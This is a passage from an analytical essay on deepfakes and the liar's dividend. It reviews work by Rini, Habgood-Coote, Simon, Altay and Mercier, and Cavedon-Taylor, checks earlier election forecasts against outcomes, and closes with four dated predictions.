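Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worries more about honesty than about false beliefs. Recordings expose lies. In 1974, after Richard Nixon had spent months denying any part in the Watergate cover-up, his own office tape showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. Recordings also discourage lying, because people know they may have been recorded. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his talks with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, but produced none. Many observers trusted Comey more as a result, because Comey knew about Nixon's tapes and had good reason to be careful.

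Rini forecasts a series of "backstop crises", which are public arguments about whether an important recording is real. Each one would show people that they can reasonably challenge a recording, until a recording counts for no more than somebody's word. Paintings already have that status. Rini once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple that didn't match memories of the place, and a photograph settled the question because the painter, unlike the camera, could have moved the hills. Once cameras lose that advantage, people who lie in public have less to fear, even if nobody believes a single fake.

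Rini's forecast, made in 2020, looked five or ten years ahead, to between 2025 and 2030. The arguments about recordings have already begun, as Mubarak Ardol's denial and the doubts raised by Tesla's lawyers show. There is little evidence for the rest of the forecast. Ardol's denial failed, and in American experiments in 2021, denials had little effect against video. The part that would matter most is whether public figures lie more now because they are less afraid of being recorded, and nobody seems to have measured that.

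### Whether trust in sources already does the work

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that Rini misunderstands why people believe recordings. Because cameras have never guaranteed the truth, people can rely on a news photograph only because photographers and editors follow rules and punish colleagues who break them, much as people rely on a thermometer because somebody designed and maintained it properly. On this view, deepfakes are one more way of breaking the rules, and they make recordings somewhat less reliable without turning them into a different kind of evidence.

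Most of the support for this argument comes from history. William Mumler sold pictures of ghosts that he made by exposing the same plate more than once. After his trial in 1869, the New York World asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold staged scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, with the heads of real people pasted onto actors. A writer in a photographic journal said in 1884 that newspapers altered all their photographs to some degree. Professional standards changed this, rather than better cameras. By the late 1890s journalists were using "faker" as an insult, and news photographers then built their reputation on not being fakers. Digital editing set off the same fear in 1985, when a magazine put a doctored picture of a UFO on its cover and announced the end of photography as evidence.

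The argument has two weak points. Habgood-Coote was partly reassured by the poor quality of deepfakes in 2022 and the skill and data they required, but this no longer holds, since an undergraduate with public tools could make the fakes in the Irish experiment. The rules also bind only people with a reputation to lose, so they protect a newspaper reader but not somebody to whom an unknown number sends a leaked recording of a phone call. Rini adds that, unlike Photoshop, machine learning makes it easy for a forger to supply a second recording when someone doubts the first and asks for another.

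Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, reach a similar conclusion from research on audiences. They argue that misinformation is limited by demand rather than supply. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user sees few of them, and a small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions seeks them out. Attention is limited, so more fakes would mostly compete with one another. Better quality would also change little, because forgers could already make convincing pictures with Photoshop, and a crude picture or a false caption is usually enough. The liar's dividend, in their view, depends more on partisanship and trust in the liar than on technology.

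In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argue that a poor phone video from the BBC would have far more influence than a sharp one from an ordinary user, because people expect the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the picture but can hardly improve the reputation of whoever posts it. They also cite a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people told true news from false news well and were more likely to err by doubting true news than by believing false news.

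*Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote somebody, because deception could have legal and social consequences for them. The crayons and game cards in the 2026 attack ads fit this pattern, but the same restraint doesn't apply to anonymous forgers.

These sceptics are probably right about most of what most people watch. They describe the bottom row of the table of assumed sources, where a viewer loses four points to believable fakes. But the recordings that bring down officials are often leaks, which start in the top row. A trusted outlet can move a leak to the bottom row only if its reporters can check it, and sometimes nothing is left to check. The sceptics also rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. In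 a country where people trust no outlet, almost no recordings belong in the bottom row.

### The catch-22

Cavedon-Taylor suggests that more trust could make people more vulnerable to fakes rather than protect them. The argument starts from the observation that deepfakes have harmed women and helped fraudsters but have not disrupted an election. The proposed explanation is that voters already expect politicians to exaggerate and lie, so they dismiss one more doubtful clip, and forgers have little reason to make one.

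Suppose reforms such as penalties for lying and better fact-checking made politics more truthful. Voters would come to trust political information more, so a believable fake would do more damage and people would have more reason to make one. Democracies must therefore either put up with dishonest politics or clean it up and become easier to deceive. Cavedon-Taylor presents this as a possibility to prepare for, not a prediction, and as one reason against reform that other reasons may outweigh.

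The argument assumes that trust in politicians would spread to anonymous clips of them, and Cavedon-Taylor offers no evidence for this beyond its plausibility. More honest politics would also protect voters against fakes in two other ways. Voters would think any given scandal less likely, so they would start out more doubtful of a recording of one. A politician's denial would also be stronger evidence that a recording was fake. In the earlier example of the governor, a denial raised the chance of a fake from 30% to 46%. If guilty politicians denied only one in ten genuine recordings, instead of half, the same denial would raise it to 81%.

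Cavedon-Taylor answers a version of this objection by arguing that a politician would need extraordinary credibility for both supporters and opponents to accept a denial, and that people should investigate a believable recording anyway. That is true, but it is much better to start an investigation at 81% than at 46%.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts are now old enough to check. The Cardiff essay cites one from 2019 by Hao Li, a computer scientist who makes digital faces. Cavedon-Taylor quotes Nathan Colaner and Michael Quinn on the 2020 US election. Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023) reports what Nancy Gibbs, director of a Harvard centre on media and politics, expected of 2024. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, by Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, cites a warning by Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission. Hany Farid, the forensics expert,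 gave a forecast in August 2024 for *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Li, 2019: "perfectly real" deepfakes within a year | Too early. People still judged 86% of Groh's videos with sound correctly in 2021 |
| Colaner and Quinn, 2020: a chilling effect on that year's election | No sign of one |
| Gibbs, 2023: history will see 2024 as the first AI election | Doubtful. US campaigns spent far more on AI ads in 2026 |
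| Jourová, before the 2024 votes: deepfakes could work like an atomic bomb on voters' preferences | The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI changed results |
| Farid, 2024: AI misinformation will definitely affect the election, by an unknown amount | Nobody can check it |

The forecast about technology was right about the direction of change but not the date. The forecasts about elections were either wrong or too vague to test. A forecast that doesn't specify the size of an effect can't be proved wrong, because an effect too small to measure would satisfy it.

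The sceptics made more accurate forecasts. Simon, Altay and Mercier called the fears overblown before 2024 began. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) comes from researchers who had also predicted that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse. About half of the cases they examined weren't deceptive, but they could examine only cases that somebody had noticed. Calvet-Bademunt points out that data were scarce and that the conclusions might not apply to local elections or to later technology.

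Some effects appeared that few people had stressed. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), after the public had heard for months that a surge of fakes was coming, people argued over whether a real photograph of Kamala Harris's crowd was fake. Doubters pointed out that the crowd wasn't reflected in the side of the plane, but that side was angled away from the crowd. Motyl and Gurley, in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, report that 47% of US voters said they sometimes saw election content that they thought AI had made. That figure measures suspicion, not the number of fakes, and suspicion sets p in the calculation of the best cut-off.

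### Four predictions

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that the effects of AI are hard to trace because people add it to processes that were already complicated. The predictions below therefore concern events and test results that an outsider can count. The probabilities are judgements based on the evidence above and were not calculated with the formula.

1. By December 31, 2028, the median d′ will be below 0.5 in published tests where at least 500 people judge real recordings and AI-made ones without captions or accounts, and where the AI-made ones show ordinary scenes and come from generators released in 2027 or later. Probability: 75%. At that level, people get at most 60% right on an even mix. The main reason for doubt is that some new generators still have a recognisable look, as the portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 did in 2025. A median of 0.5 or more would refute the prediction,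 and it needs at least three such tests to count either way.

2. By the same date, in the largest published experiment that shows a politician's supporters and opponents the same damaging but believable recording, supporters will be at least 15 percentage points more likely to call it fake. Probability: 65%, if anyone runs an experiment with at least 1,000 people. The calculation about Ruth and Omar suggests a much larger gap, but the Pelosi experiment found no clear one. A gap of less than 15 points would refute it.

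3. Between January 1, 2027 and the US election on November 7, 2028, a candidate for president, senator or governor will say that AI made a damaging recording of them, and at least two news organisations or forensic teams will then show that the recording is genuine. Probability: 80%. A false denial costs little, and it becomes easier to believe as generators improve. If election day comes without such a case, the prediction is wrong.

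4. Through December 31, 2028, no court or election authority anywhere will annul a national election because of an AI-made recording. Probability: 95%. Big national races attract journalists and opponents who expose fakes quickly, and a court would need proof of an effect that pollsters can't measure. For that second reason, a correct prediction would be only weak evidence that fakes are harmless. A single annulment in which the ruling gives an AI-made recording as a main ground would refute it.
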